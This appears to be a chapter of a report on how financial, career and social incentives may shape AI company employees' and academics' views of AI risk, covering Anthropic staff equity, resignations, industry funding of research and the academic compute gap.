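Staff at chemical companies are less worried about risk than academics are. The interviews with frontier AI staff and the public warnings do not fit this pattern, but the surveys of AI researchers partly do. Company experts were more optimistic and trusted companies more, although academic and industry researchers gave the same median odds of extinction.

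Whether frontier developers' staff are unusually worried about societal risk depends on the comparison group. Anthropic's staff are probably more worried than a typical computer science professor, but they may be less worried than other people in the AI safety community, from which the company drew most of its early employees.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left the foundation Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025 to help write the document that describes how its model Claude should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) wrote that he was substantially more worried about misaligned AI causing an existential catastrophe than the typical leader or staff member at the company. A critic of the company describes a similar difference in *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously*. The critic and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at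 Anthropic, agreed that much of their dispute depended on whether there was a 15 percent chance that aligning superintelligence would require a pause of ten years or more. Hatfield-Dodds put the chance at about 5 percent.

The critic suspects that Anthropic's employees have biased reasons for thinking the risk so low, but admits that this has been harder to prove than expected. The evidence here is impressions and a single conversation rather than measurements. If it is typical, Anthropic's staff might be less worried than their peers outside the company, as the industry toxicologists were, but still far more alarmed than most academics.

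### Selection, influence and exit

The toxicology and nuclear waste surveys questioned people only once, so they cannot show whether companies attract scientists who already worry less about risk or cause them to worry less after they join. The same problem arises with AI companies, whose staff may differ from outsiders because of who joined (selection), because working there changed their minds (influence), or because people who disagreed left (exit).

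Suppose 60 of a company's 100 employees fear an AI catastrophe, and a survey some years later finds that 75 percent do. Employment, pay and self-selection could each have produced this increase.

| Process | What happened | Share who are worried |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The company hired 60 more people, all of them worried | 120 of 160, or 75% |
| Influence | 15 employees who had not been worried changed their minds | 75 of 100, or 75% |
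| Exit | 20 employees who were not worried left | 60 of 80, or 75% |

Each process can also work in the opposite direction, and two of them can offset each other. A company could recruit very frightened people, reassure them a little every year, and still have staff who are more frightened than the average academic.

### Who joins

Selection clearly mattered at Anthropic's founding. Seven OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, left to start the company in 2021. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), former employees said the seven left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and could not be trusted to control such a powerful technology. Some said personal conflicts between Sam Altman and Dario Amodei also played a part. Many of Anthropic's first recruits came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence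 and reason to do the most good. Its members came to rank AI among humanity's most neglected risks.

The departure of Anthropic's founders from OpenAI would have lowered the average level of worry at OpenAI and given Anthropic a very worried staff, even if nobody at either company had changed their mind.

Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, and the reasons for joining have changed. In 2021 it was a start-up without a product, but by 2026 recruits could expect shares in one of the world's most valuable companies. Three former employees and two people familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson replied that the company remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre.

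Fore (2026) reported in August that Anthropic's leaders were concerned about staff putting money before the mission, and that the company had begun to raise the subject in its "culture interviews" with job candidates. The interviews are a deliberate form of selection, but a candidate who mainly wants the money has an obvious reason to hide it.

If high pay has brought in people who care less about the danger, recent recruits should be less worried than those who joined early. Samuel Marks's impression that more senior people at Anthropic worry more fits this explanation. But senior people could also worry more because they see more alarming evidence or because they have spent years among worried colleagues.

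### Shares and salaries

The sums involved are large enough to influence almost anyone. Compton (2026) put the combined equity of Anthropic's about 5,300 employees at $232 billion when the company listed in November, an average of nearly $44 million each. A 10 percent fall in the share price would reduce that average by more than $4 million. The typical employee probably has much less than the average, since Fore (2026) reported that at least 400 early hires would have $100 million or more.

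Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Until then, an employee who argues for cancelling a profitable model is arguing for a decision that would lower the value of their own shares.

Owning shares in the company may affect what staff think should be done about the danger more than how large they think it is. Shares give employees a clear incentive to oppose anything that would stop the company from earning money. It is less clear that shares lead them to give lower odds of catastrophe, because if warnings impress investors, as some critics believe, employees with shares gain from sounding alarmed. An employee could sincerely put the chance of extinction at 10 percent and still be too quick to conclude that the company should carry on. The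 sponsored drug studies had a similar weakness, since their conclusions could be more favorable than their results.

Equity still gives staff a financial incentive when they plan to donate it. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their equity. At the price of the initial share sale, the pledged portion was worth $112 billion, and the founders would keep about $28 billion between them. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) noted that the pledge does not bind them and that its value depends on the share price. Anthropic also matches employees' donations, by as much as three to one. An employee who plans to spend every dollar on fighting malaria has a good reason to want the shares to rise, and might act on that reason more readily than on a wish for a bigger house.

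Carlsmith accepted that shares and a high salary could distort his judgement. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value, but acknowledged that some risk would remain. In *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, a set of notes on the company's own *Core Views on AI Safety*, Matuschak objected that the company's statement does not discuss what its founders, funders and employees stand to gain. Matuschak expected all of them to face enormous incentives to speed up, and thought any claim that they would resist needed proper justification.

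### Colleagues and what staff can say

Colleagues may influence employees as much as money does. Carlsmith worried that an AI company might be something of an echo chamber and planned to stay in touch with people who held other views. He had published many of his main beliefs about AI before he joined, so readers can check whether his views change.

Carlsmith declined to promise that he would never move closer to his colleagues' opinions, since he might learn something from them. Such a change would not prove that he had lost his objectivity. Outsiders will find the company's influence hard to judge, because an employee who has absorbed its prejudices may say the same thing as one who has seen better evidence.

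Working at such a company can be both frightening and tempting. Vendrov (2026), in *Anthropic are the Good Guys*, recalled a "fear-greed complex" that had been paralysing at Anthropic three years earlier and had since spread through the San Francisco Bay Area. The business analyst Ben Thompson saw a different danger in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (2026), arguing that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to pursue its business interests aggressively. If he is right, sincere fear could make staff more willing to compete hard, because they would see each commercial success as a gain for safety.

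Employment can also change what people say without changing what they think. Carlsmith agreed to get Anthropic's approval for public writing about his work there. He can write freely about other subjects as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, but he promised to keep the communications staff informally updated about his plans for writing on AI. He still expected some friction from social pressure, confidential information and lack of time. Hubinger's comments show that staff can be very blunt in public, but they don't show how many others hold back.

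### Who leaves

People who resign in protest are usually more worried about societal risk than the colleagues who stay. Each departure therefore makes the remaining staff slightly less worried on average, which may counteract any tendency for worried people to join these companies.

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked him to sign a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise it. He refused, although this could have cost him $2 million in equity, according to Alexander. OpenAI released most former staff from these terms after they became public that May. After leaving, Kokotajlo founded a nonprofit that warns about AI, and he puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80 percent.

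Such clauses make the silence of former employees hard to interpret. Someone who has signed one and says nothing may be content, or may be protecting several years' pay. In the second case, outsiders would undercount the critics, because they would hear mainly from the few who could afford to refuse. OpenAI is not the only company to be criticized over this, and Carlsmith lists secret non-disparagement agreements among the controversies that Anthropic has faced.

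Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 led Hubinger to speak out, also gave up money. He worked on pretraining and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before he would have received any of its shares. Most other researchers who resigned over safety left after years of work, presumably with their shares secured. Coxon told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, though he still had equity in OpenAI.

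Coxon's sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere, and weaker evidence that he was right. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors, but he expected pressure to make companies cut corners or skip steps in overseeing their models. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stressed that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate given the pressure, not fake. Coxon also did not think private companies should decide by themselves to build such systems.

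Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon, according to the Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Hubinger accepted nearly all of a resigning colleague's argument but stayed. On the day of the stock-market listing, Coxon spoke outside Anthropic's headquarters to more than 100 protesters who wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement.

Alexander argues that people at AI companies are no more likely to raise the alarm than those who have left. But his examples of former staff are all people who spoke out. Someone who left because they found the talk of extinction silly, or because another company paid better, would rarely make the news.

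### How researchers could tell them apart

The best evidence would come from surveying the same people anonymously when they apply for a job, a year or two after they start, and again after they leave. The survey would also include people who turned down an offer, because they resemble recruits but never experienced the company. If, when they apply, recruits are already more worried than those who later decline, self-selection is part of the cause. If the two groups start with similar views that later diverge, influence or information from inside the company is the more likely cause. Comparing leavers with stayers would show the effect of leaving, provided no contract stops the leavers from answering.

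Researchers could run an easier test in the spring of 2027, once employees can sell their shares. They could check whether those who sell most become more willing to support a pause, and compare them with staff at a company whose rules on selling did not change. People who sell may already have been more pessimistic about the company, so the researchers would need to know their earlier views. The test would not measure the effect of pressure from colleagues.

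An experiment could borrow the idea behind the toxicology questionnaire. Researchers would show staff at frontier AI companies and academics the same safety test of an AI model, but randomly assign half of each group to see a reassuring result and the other half an alarming one. If company staff trusted the test when the result was reassuring and doubted it when the result was alarming, while academics treated both results alike, that would be much better evidence of motivated reasoning than a difference in the two groups' estimates of the risk of extinction.

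### "Better us than someone less careful"

Many worried employees stay because they think leaving would not stop the technology. They reason that if somebody will build superintelligence anyway, it is better for a careful company to be among the leaders.

Carlsmith puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's entire future at 10% or more, and thinks Anthropic could play an important part in this. He believes that no company has an adequate plan, and that the benefits of superintelligence do not currently justify the risk of building it. He thinks the only viable excuse for trying is that someone else may build it otherwise. In a wiser and better coordinated world, he writes, no company would be allowed to do what Anthropic is doing.

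He still thinks the world is probably better off with Anthropic in it. A frontier developer can study the most capable models and publish what it learns, set an example for the industry, and give governments credible evidence of danger. He weighs these benefits against the harm the company does by intensifying the race and making dangerous systems arrive sooner.

The argument that the company does good depends on whether its safety work removes more risk than its competition adds. Suppose the chance of catastrophe would be 20 percent without the company, and its safety work removes 3 percentage points. If its competition adds 2 points, the risk falls to 19 percent. If its competition adds 5, the risk rises to 22 percent. Nobody knows how to measure either effect, so an honest person could reach either conclusion.

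Carlsmith points out that an employee can do good inside an organisation that does harm overall, and he cites Hubinger as someone whose work at Anthropic seems worthwhile. If a safety researcher leaves, the company may barely slow down but understand its models much less well. But Carlsmith admits that his own presence may lead people to trust Anthropic more than they should, and that the company already employs so many safety researchers that they may start to think alike.

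The reasoning is also convenient, because it supports keeping a well-paid and fascinating job. Staff at any company can use it. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google, and Anthropic's founders later distrusted OpenAI. If employees at three rival companies each believe that theirs is the most careful, at least two groups are wrong. Coxon told Mills that people inside Anthropic sometimes seemed excessively paranoid about OpenAI and China, which helped them justify pushing ahead.

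Amodei's defence, in the reply that Mowshowitz reproduced, is that a company influences its rivals far more when it is at the frontier. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), the pseudonymous critic CA23 accepts part of this, and thinks that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices and that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. But CA23 believes the company plans to race ahead and then spend its lead on safety research, and expects that lead to be less than a month. That would leave so little time for safety research that the company would not be much better than a less careful one.

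Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. Anthropic could be more careful than its rivals and still be the most dangerous if it is the first to build something it cannot control.

In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (2026) argues that anyone who builds a dangerous technology on the grounds that others would do it worse must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. He does not claim to know whether building it on those grounds is right, but he thinks Amodei falls short of that responsibility. By Soares's account, when the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans, Amodei turned to insisting that Coxon had not mainly been criticising Anthropic.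 Coxon rejected that description almost immediately.

People can guard against a convenient argument by deciding in advance what would make them reject it. Carlsmith said that he would have a strong reason to leave Anthropic if working there stopped him from writing publicly as he wanted to, and that he hoped to admit his mistake and leave if he came to think he should never have joined. He also thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race even if nobody else does, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

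## What academics and civil-society critics stand to gain or lose

Academics and campaigners hold no company shares that would lose value if AI development slowed, but their careers depend on publications, grants or donations, and the respect of their colleagues. What they say about AI can affect all of these, and some of these rewards encourage alarm while others discourage it.

### What universities reward

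Academics advance by publishing, and some philosophers think journals favour papers that criticise AI. Königs (2025), in *The Negativity Crisis of AI Ethics*, argued that the institutions of AI ethics push researchers to portray AI critically, which makes the field's overall picture one-sided. Victor Kumar, a philosopher who is enthusiastic about AI, agreed in *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* (Open Questions). He wrote that journals are far more likely to accept an article that criticises AI than one that praises it, and that philosophy grants go largely to people who can describe an ethical problem that needs research.

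Kumar gives no acceptance rates, and a literature full of problems need not be biased, just as medical journals aren't biased because they are full of disease. A better test would be to send reviewers pairs of papers that differ only in whether they reach a favourable conclusion about AI. Even if Kumar is right, the pressure mainly raises concern about present harms. His list of the field's usual topics includes algorithmic bias, surveillance, exploited workers and unemployment, and only "value misalignment" comes close to loss of control.

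Universities also reward novelty, which can encourage or discourage research on societal risk. The first researcher to find a new kind of failure in a model earns more credit than the tenth to confirm that it is rare. But papers about human extinction are hard to publish in disciplines that expect measurements, because nobody can collect data on an event that has not happened.

Grants draw researchers towards whatever funders care about. Mohamed Abdalla, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, that to get hired, academics must show they can bring in money, and to get tenure, even more. He expects them to adjust their questions to suit funders, even if nobody asks them to.

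Wanting their colleagues' respect probably discourages academics in most departments from giving the gravest warnings. The academics in Field's survey leaned slightly towards thinking that people overstate catastrophic risk, so a young researcher who predicts catastrophe may look foolish to the people who decide on promotions. A sceptic in a group of AI safety researchers would have the same problem. Comparing what academics say publicly and anonymously would show how much each pressure matters.

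### The threat to older expertise

Large-scale training can make hard-won knowledge less valuable. A linguist who spent twenty years writing grammatical rules for translation software may see a company with enough chips do better with a model that learned from raw text. Kumar and his research group argue that AI may soon make the knowledge of cultural elites abundant and easy to obtain, which would lower their status. Kumar cites the psychologist Paul Bloom's suggestion that asking academics about AI is like asking taxi drivers about Uber. A more everyday grievance is that academics must redesign courses to stop students handing in AI-written essays.

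In the Leiden Declaration, published in June 2026, a group of mathematicians warned that AI could disrupt how their profession hires, funds and recognises people, according to *Mathematicians warn of AI threats to profession as industry encroaches*. They also warned that AI could leave out researchers who lack access to the companies' tools or refuse to use them.

Educated people in general seem to feel exposed to job losses. In a survey of 51,993 Americans that YouGov conducted for Anthropic (2026) in November and December 2025, people with postgraduate degrees were nearly 10 percentage points more likely to worry about job losses than people with a high school education or less.

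The idea that this threat changes how experts judge the wider risks of AI is a conjecture that no study appears to have tested. The threat could lead one expert to stress the damage AI does and another to insist that the models understand nothing, a view that would make catastrophe seem less likely. Researchers could learn more by surveying mathematicians every year as AI takes over more of their work, along with scholars in a discipline where AI has made less progress.

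Critics who have staked their reputations on AI's limits also have a reason to keep denying progress, and they lose credibility if the progress becomes obvious. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Have you also noticed that AI ethics people are more silent lately* argued that AI ethics researchers' worst mistake was to dismiss the technology's promise while attacking its harms. Some of them had called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they string words together without understanding them. The phrase originally referred to problems that still exist, but it came to sound merely partisan.

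### Company money in universities

Technology companies fund many of the academics who might criticise them. In the best-known count, *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) searched the CVs and websites of 267 research professors of computer science at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for grants or awards from 14 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They also looked for wider financial ties, such as a company-funded doctorate or any past job at one of the companies. They counted any professor who had published at least one paper on AI ethics between January 2015 and April 2020 as working on the subject.

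The percentages that Abdalla and Abdalla emphasise exclude the many professors who had published too little information to be classified. The last column of the table below gives the lowest possible share, if none of those professors had a tie, and the highest, if all of them did.

| Group and type of tie | Yes | No | Unknown | Share of known cases | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All professors, direct funding | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29–73% |
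| AI researchers, direct funding | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36–74% |
| AI ethics authors, direct funding | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39–71% |
| All professors, any financial tie | 125 | 23 | 119 | 84% | 47–91% |
| AI ethics authors, any financial tie | 32 | 1 | 16 | 97% | 65–98% |

Even the lowest figures show that ties are common. But professors who had written on ethics were no more likely to have direct funding than AI researchers in general, so the count is no evidence that companies were singling out ethicists.

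The 97 percent figure is less alarming than it sounds, because it counts a student internship the same as a current grant. The philosopher Craig Callender, who is sympathetic to the project, called the data dated and "super small". The count ended a year before Anthropic existed, and as Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge, four elite universities cannot represent all of academia. People also tend to drop the qualifications when they repeat the figures. Princeton CITP's *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?* states that 84 percent of computer science professors receive industry funding. That appears to be the share with any financial tie at those four universities, excluding the 119 professors whose ties were unknown.

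A more basic objection is that the study counts who took money but doesn't compare their opinions with those of people who didn't. Abdalla and Abdalla argue by analogy with tobacco companies, which funded research that might attribute lung cancer to other causes, such as keeping pet birds. They admit choosing the analogy partly to provoke a "negative gut reaction". They think technology companies' money can sway academics without anyone intending it, and they do not claim that the companies set out to do so. One of them includes himself in this worry because he was once an intern at Google.

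Companies also help to run academic conferences. At NeurIPS, all but one of the workshops on ethics or fairness between 2015 and 2019 had an organiser with a current or recent job at a large technology company, and the remaining workshop featured the heads of AI at big banks.

One would expect company funding to soften criticism of what the funder sells. Its effect on talk of catastrophe is less clear, because AI companies also fund research on extinction, which Kumar suspects may be another form of advertising. A company's rivals can also fund criticism of it. Google dismissed the work of the Campaign for Accountability, a nonprofit that had criticised it, because the group's funders included the software company Oracle. Abdalla and Abdalla point out that, in doing so, Google accepted their argument that a funder's interests can distort research.

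### Ties that readers cannot see

Readers can allow for a conflict of interest only if they know about it, and recent work on social media research suggests that they often do not. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They looked for authors who had worked for, received funding from, or collaborated with staff at Meta, X, Google or Microsoft within the three to five years that the journals' disclosure rules cover.

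They found such ties for 49 percent of the articles, but a reader could have identified a tie from the article itself in only 20 percent. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 percent had ties. Editors with industry ties handled about a third of the articles that had an academic editor, and none of the published articles disclosed this.

Only 21 percent of individual authors had a company tie, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79 percent of all the years of company funding and collaboration. The share of articles with a tie was higher, at 49 percent, because well-connected researchers publish often in these journals and an article counts if even one of its authors has a tie.

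Research with industry ties was also more likely than other research to study how users share misinformation, and less likely to study how the platforms themselves behave. That would suit a company that hoped to blame its users, but companies may have found it easier to work with researchers who already studied users. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they cannot show that the money caused the difference. "Collaboration" is also a broad category, since writing one paper with a Microsoft employee gives a researcher much less reason to please the company than a salary would.

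The study is about social media, so its percentages may not hold for AI risk. But company funding does seem to be associated with influence in AI research. Gnewuch (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, analysed about 49,800 conference papers from 1998 to 2022 and found that those with Big Tech funding were cited more and were more insular in what they cited. The companies may have picked the best researchers, whose papers would have been cited more with any funder.

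Philosophy is a new target for this money. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher of science and one of Bak-Coleman's co-authors, told *Science* that there had been "much, much more connection" between industry and philosophy in the past five years (reprinted in UC Irvine's *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures*, 2026). She and Callender wrote an open letter asking philosophy journals to make authors declare their ties. It had about 170 signatures when they explained their reasons in *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up* (2026). Several philosophers with industry ties supported disclosure, though one of them, Patrick Lin, doubted that he could work out who had paid for all his conference trips in the past 20 years.

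### Philanthropic money on both sides

Much of the philanthropic funding in this field favors people who are concerned about AI risk. A recent *Request for Proposals* from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, offered grants of typically $200,000 to $2 million a year for projects that reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Academics could apply, but those who think these risks are negligible would struggle to do so honestly.

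Critics say that such money bought influence for a point of view. In October 2023, Fortune (2023) reported Politico's finding that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress away from rules that would restrain companies immediately. One person quoted in Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* called the money behind such posts "overwhelmingly lopsided". The Horizon Institute, which ran one such fellowship programme, responded in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* that it pursued no particular policy goals and did not screen applicants for their beliefs.

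The money created jobs for people who worry about catastrophe, but that doesn't show the money caused their worry. Foundations choose applicants who already share their concerns, a selection effect like the one at Anthropic. Researchers could compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with applicants who narrowly missed one. If the winners became more alarmed than the others over the next few years, the funding would be a likely cause. If the two groups' views stayed similar, the money could still have changed what legislators hear, because the winners can afford to spend their time on AI risk and some of the others cannot.

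Critics of AI companies now have wealthy funders too. The MacArthur Foundation says that it and nine other foundations, including Ford, Mellon and Omidyar Network, have promised $500 million over five years through a coalition called Humanity AI. According to Causeartist, nine organisations received $500,000 each in 2026, including the AI Now Institute and the DAIR Institute, two research groups known for criticising AI companies.

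This money favours work on present harms. Humanity AI's members must give to at least one of five causes, which the Chronicle of Philanthropy lists as democracy, education, artists, work and personal security. Campaigning against job losses fits these causes much more easily than campaigning about loss of control. Kumar makes a similar complaint about Mellon, which dominates humanities funding and decided in 2020 to put social justice first in all its grants. He cites academics who say they twisted their research to qualify. Kumar disclosed that the John Templeton Foundation supported his own essay.

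Donors sometimes fund both sides. The Packard Foundation belongs to Humanity AI, but it also gave $450,000 in 2025 and 2026 for meetings where leading scientists work together on reducing AI risks (Packard Foundation, *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*).

### What public trust rewards

Outsiders also have more public trust than AI companies, which cannot easily buy it. In Anthropic's survey, only 15 percent of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed. The figure was 20 percent for the federal government and 43 percent for independent experts. Anthropic had no reason to exaggerate a result so unflattering to companies like itself.

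That lead of 28 points is valuable to academics and campaigners, who want legislators to consult them and donors to support them. It depends on their seeming independent, and the easiest way to show independence is to disagree with the companies. Experts gain by warning about a product that its maker calls safe. They can also gain by calling it a sales pitch when a company says its product might kill everyone, as Serazio and Marx have done. Outsiders who share the companies' fears can still show independence by criticising how the companies behave, as Bengio does when he urges employees to quit. The wish to seem independent could make some outsiders sound more worried than the companies and others less worried.

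Public opinion also affects which dangers critics benefit from discussing. Sixty-four percent of the people surveyed worried about job losses, 56 percent about becoming unable to think without AI and 52 percent about misinformation. They mentioned criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue". A campaign group that needs donations from the public would do better to talk about jobs than about extinction.

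The survey gives only limited support to this reasoning. Respondents were asked whom they trusted to make decisions, not whose risk estimates they believed. "Independent experts" is also a flattering label that identifies no person or employer, and respondents weren't asked whether a professor with a Google grant would qualify. Being wrong can damage an expert's reputation, which should discourage exaggeration, but this check is weak for predictions about extinction. Nobody would be left to criticise a forecaster who wrongly ruled it out, and one who warns of it by 2100 will probably have retired before anyone can call the warning a mistake.

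### The split between ethics and safety

Most academics who specialise in the dangers of AI work in one of two research communities. AI ethics researchers study present harms, such as unfair decisions by algorithms. AI safety researchers study how to keep powerful systems reliable and under control, and many of them fear catastrophe.

AI safety and AI ethics researchers seldom write papers together. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025 and used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. Only 9.5 percent used keywords from both fields. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one community, compared with about half if safety-only and ethics-only authors had paired up at random.

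Much of the collaboration between the two sides depends on a few people. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors from the network, the share of collaborations that included both sides fell from about 17 percent to 9 percent.

The communities overlap more than the figure of 83.1 percent suggests. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51 percent had used keywords from both fields. "Safety" in this study also includes technical work on making models robust, which someone can do without fearing extinction. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) examined 3,555 papers and found that both communities were concerned about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

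Researchers who move between AI ethics and AI safety probably face professional disadvantages. An ethics researcher who takes up loss of control may seem to be repeating company publicity or distracting people from present harms. A safety researcher who turns to discrimination may hear engineers complain that ethicists' demands for "justice" are too vague to build into a system. Both would have to win over new reviewers and funders. These obstacles could lead specialists to stress the danger their own community studies and say little about the other. But Roytburg and Miller measured who works together, not what happens to people who switch. Tracking the later jobs, grants and citations of researchers who switched would show whether switching harms a career.

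### Whether the incentives are comparable

AI developers have far more money at stake than their outside critics. The average Anthropic employee held nearly $44 million in shares when the company listed, while even a $2 million grant mostly pays for a research project and leaves the professor no richer. Humanity AI's pledge comes to $100 million a year, roughly what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure each day in the third quarter of 2026.

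Companies can also gain a lot of influence by funding a small share of the research. Kumar argued that a few industry-funded enthusiasts hardly skew a literature that is overwhelmingly critical of AI. In the discussion below O'Connor and Callender's article, Callender replied that public and nonprofit funders paid for most of the research linking tobacco to lung cancer, yet the minority of studies funded by industry still had an outsized effect on legislators and the press. A biased executive can also do more damage than a biased professor, because executives decide whether to start the next training run.

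The incentives of academics and company employees are arguably comparable, because incentives can affect a person's judgement out of proportion to the money involved. A $200,000 grant may decide whether a junior researcher has a job, while an early Anthropic employee with $100 million in shares would still be rich if they lost half their value. Respect from colleagues also matters a great deal to people who chose a university over a much better-paid job in industry. Kumar thinks these professional and social rewards distort philosophy more than company money does, and in the opposite direction.

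The direction of incentives matters as well as their size. Almost everyone at a frontier developer gains if the company grows. Outsiders' incentives conflict with one another, because company grants discourage criticism, Coefficient Giving pays for work on catastrophe, and Humanity AI pays for work on present harms. These pressures may partly cancel out across academia, even if each badly distorts a particular specialty.

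The gap between industry and university toxicologists cannot show which group's incentives distort its judgement more, because it would look the same whether industry toxicologists were too relaxed or university toxicologists too anxious. Historians could compare the opinions both groups gave on the same chemicals before the science was settled with the later evidence, to see which group was closer. Nobody can do this for AI catastrophe yet, though predictions about smaller AI accidents and job losses will be easier to check.

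## How lack of compute changes what academics study and believe

Academics have less compute than frontier developers, as well as different incentives. The lack of compute has changed what they study, but it is much less certain that it has also changed what they believe about the risks, because nobody seems to have measured that directly.

### The compute divide

Academic labs built around 65 percent of large-scale AI models in the early 2010s but only about 10 percent in the early 2020s, according to *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024). The study covers about 650 notable models and defines a model as large-scale if it used more compute than three-quarters of the models of its time.

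Compute also divides universities from one another. In 2012 the winners of an image-recognition contest showed how well deep learning, the method behind today's models, worked on graphics chips. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, used 171,394 computer science papers to estimate how many AI papers each kind of organisation would have published without the boom that followed. They based the estimate on branches of computer science that deep learning had barely touched. The world's largest technology firms published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than expected, and the top 50 universities published 40 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301 to 500 published 5 fewer. The firms worked mainly with elite universities, so professors there may know far more about company research than professors elsewhere.

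By 2025 academics had almost stopped building notable models by themselves. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counted 95 new notable models that year. Companies built 87 of them, universities built one, and companies and universities built five together. In 2023 universities had built 15, according to *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (2024) by Klyman, Bao and colleagues. Epoch AI decides which models are notable, partly by whether they set a record or attract many citations, so these counts describe the frontier better than they describe AI research as a whole.

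Most academics have very few GPUs, the chips that run most AI models. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, cite a 2024 survey in which the typical academic AI researcher could use about four at a time. Eighty-five percent had no budget for cloud computing. Universities as a whole have more GPUs, but still far fewer than companies. Klyman and colleagues noted that Princeton announced it was buying 300 of Nvidia's H100 chips in the same week that Meta announced it would buy 350,000.

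Grok 4's training run used about 5×10^26 FLOP. At the chip speed in the earlier cost estimate, 4×10^14 operations a second, eight chips would need

5×10^26 ÷ (8 × 4×10^14) ≈ 1.6×10^11 seconds

or about 5,000 years.

### Research that fits the hardware

Academics therefore cannot repeat a frontier training run to check what its developer reports. Even with enough chips they would struggle, because developers keep most details of how they train their models secret. According to Stanford HAI, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models in 2025 without the training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basic facts such as the amount of training data for several of their largest models.

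Contrary to common belief, academics can pretrain small models. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, found that an academic with four GPUs could reproduce Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, in 18 days. Its developers had used 64 GPUs for three days, which is more than twice as much chip time. But a run the size of Grok 4's would take about 14 million chip-days, roughly 200,000 times the 72 needed to reproduce Pythia-1B.

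Experiments on small models can also mislead. The smaller versions of GPT-3 rarely added three-digit numbers correctly, so a researcher who had trained only models the size of Pythia-1B might have concluded that language models cannot do arithmetic.

Most academics who study large models start with one that a company has already trained. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 6,517 papers about foundation models, which are large models that people adapt to many tasks. Such papers rose from 2 percent of those accepted at eight leading conferences in 2022 to 35 percent in 2024, and academics led more than three times as many as company researchers did. Though scarce compute has not driven academics away from large models, it may have affected which stage of a model's life they study. Only 13 percent of the papers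 were about pretraining, compared with 36 percent about adapting a trained model and 49 percent about running one. Researchers most often used Meta's open-weight Llama models.

Academics' share of papers has also fallen in subjects that need a lot of compute. In the 25 largest branches of machine learning, Besiroglu and colleagues found that a 10 percent rise in compute-related words in papers' abstracts went with a 1.73 percent fall in the share of papers by purely academic teams. Lack of chips is one possible reason. Another is that companies do more research in subjects where they expect to sell something, which often need a lot of compute too.

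Researchers disagree about how much a lack of compute limits them. An industry researcher quoted in *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016) thought that industry's interest in machine learning had changed the course of very few academic projects. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 26 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Many felt that academics could no longer build large systems, and one feared the creation of "an upper class of AI". Others expected clever people to find methods that need less compute.

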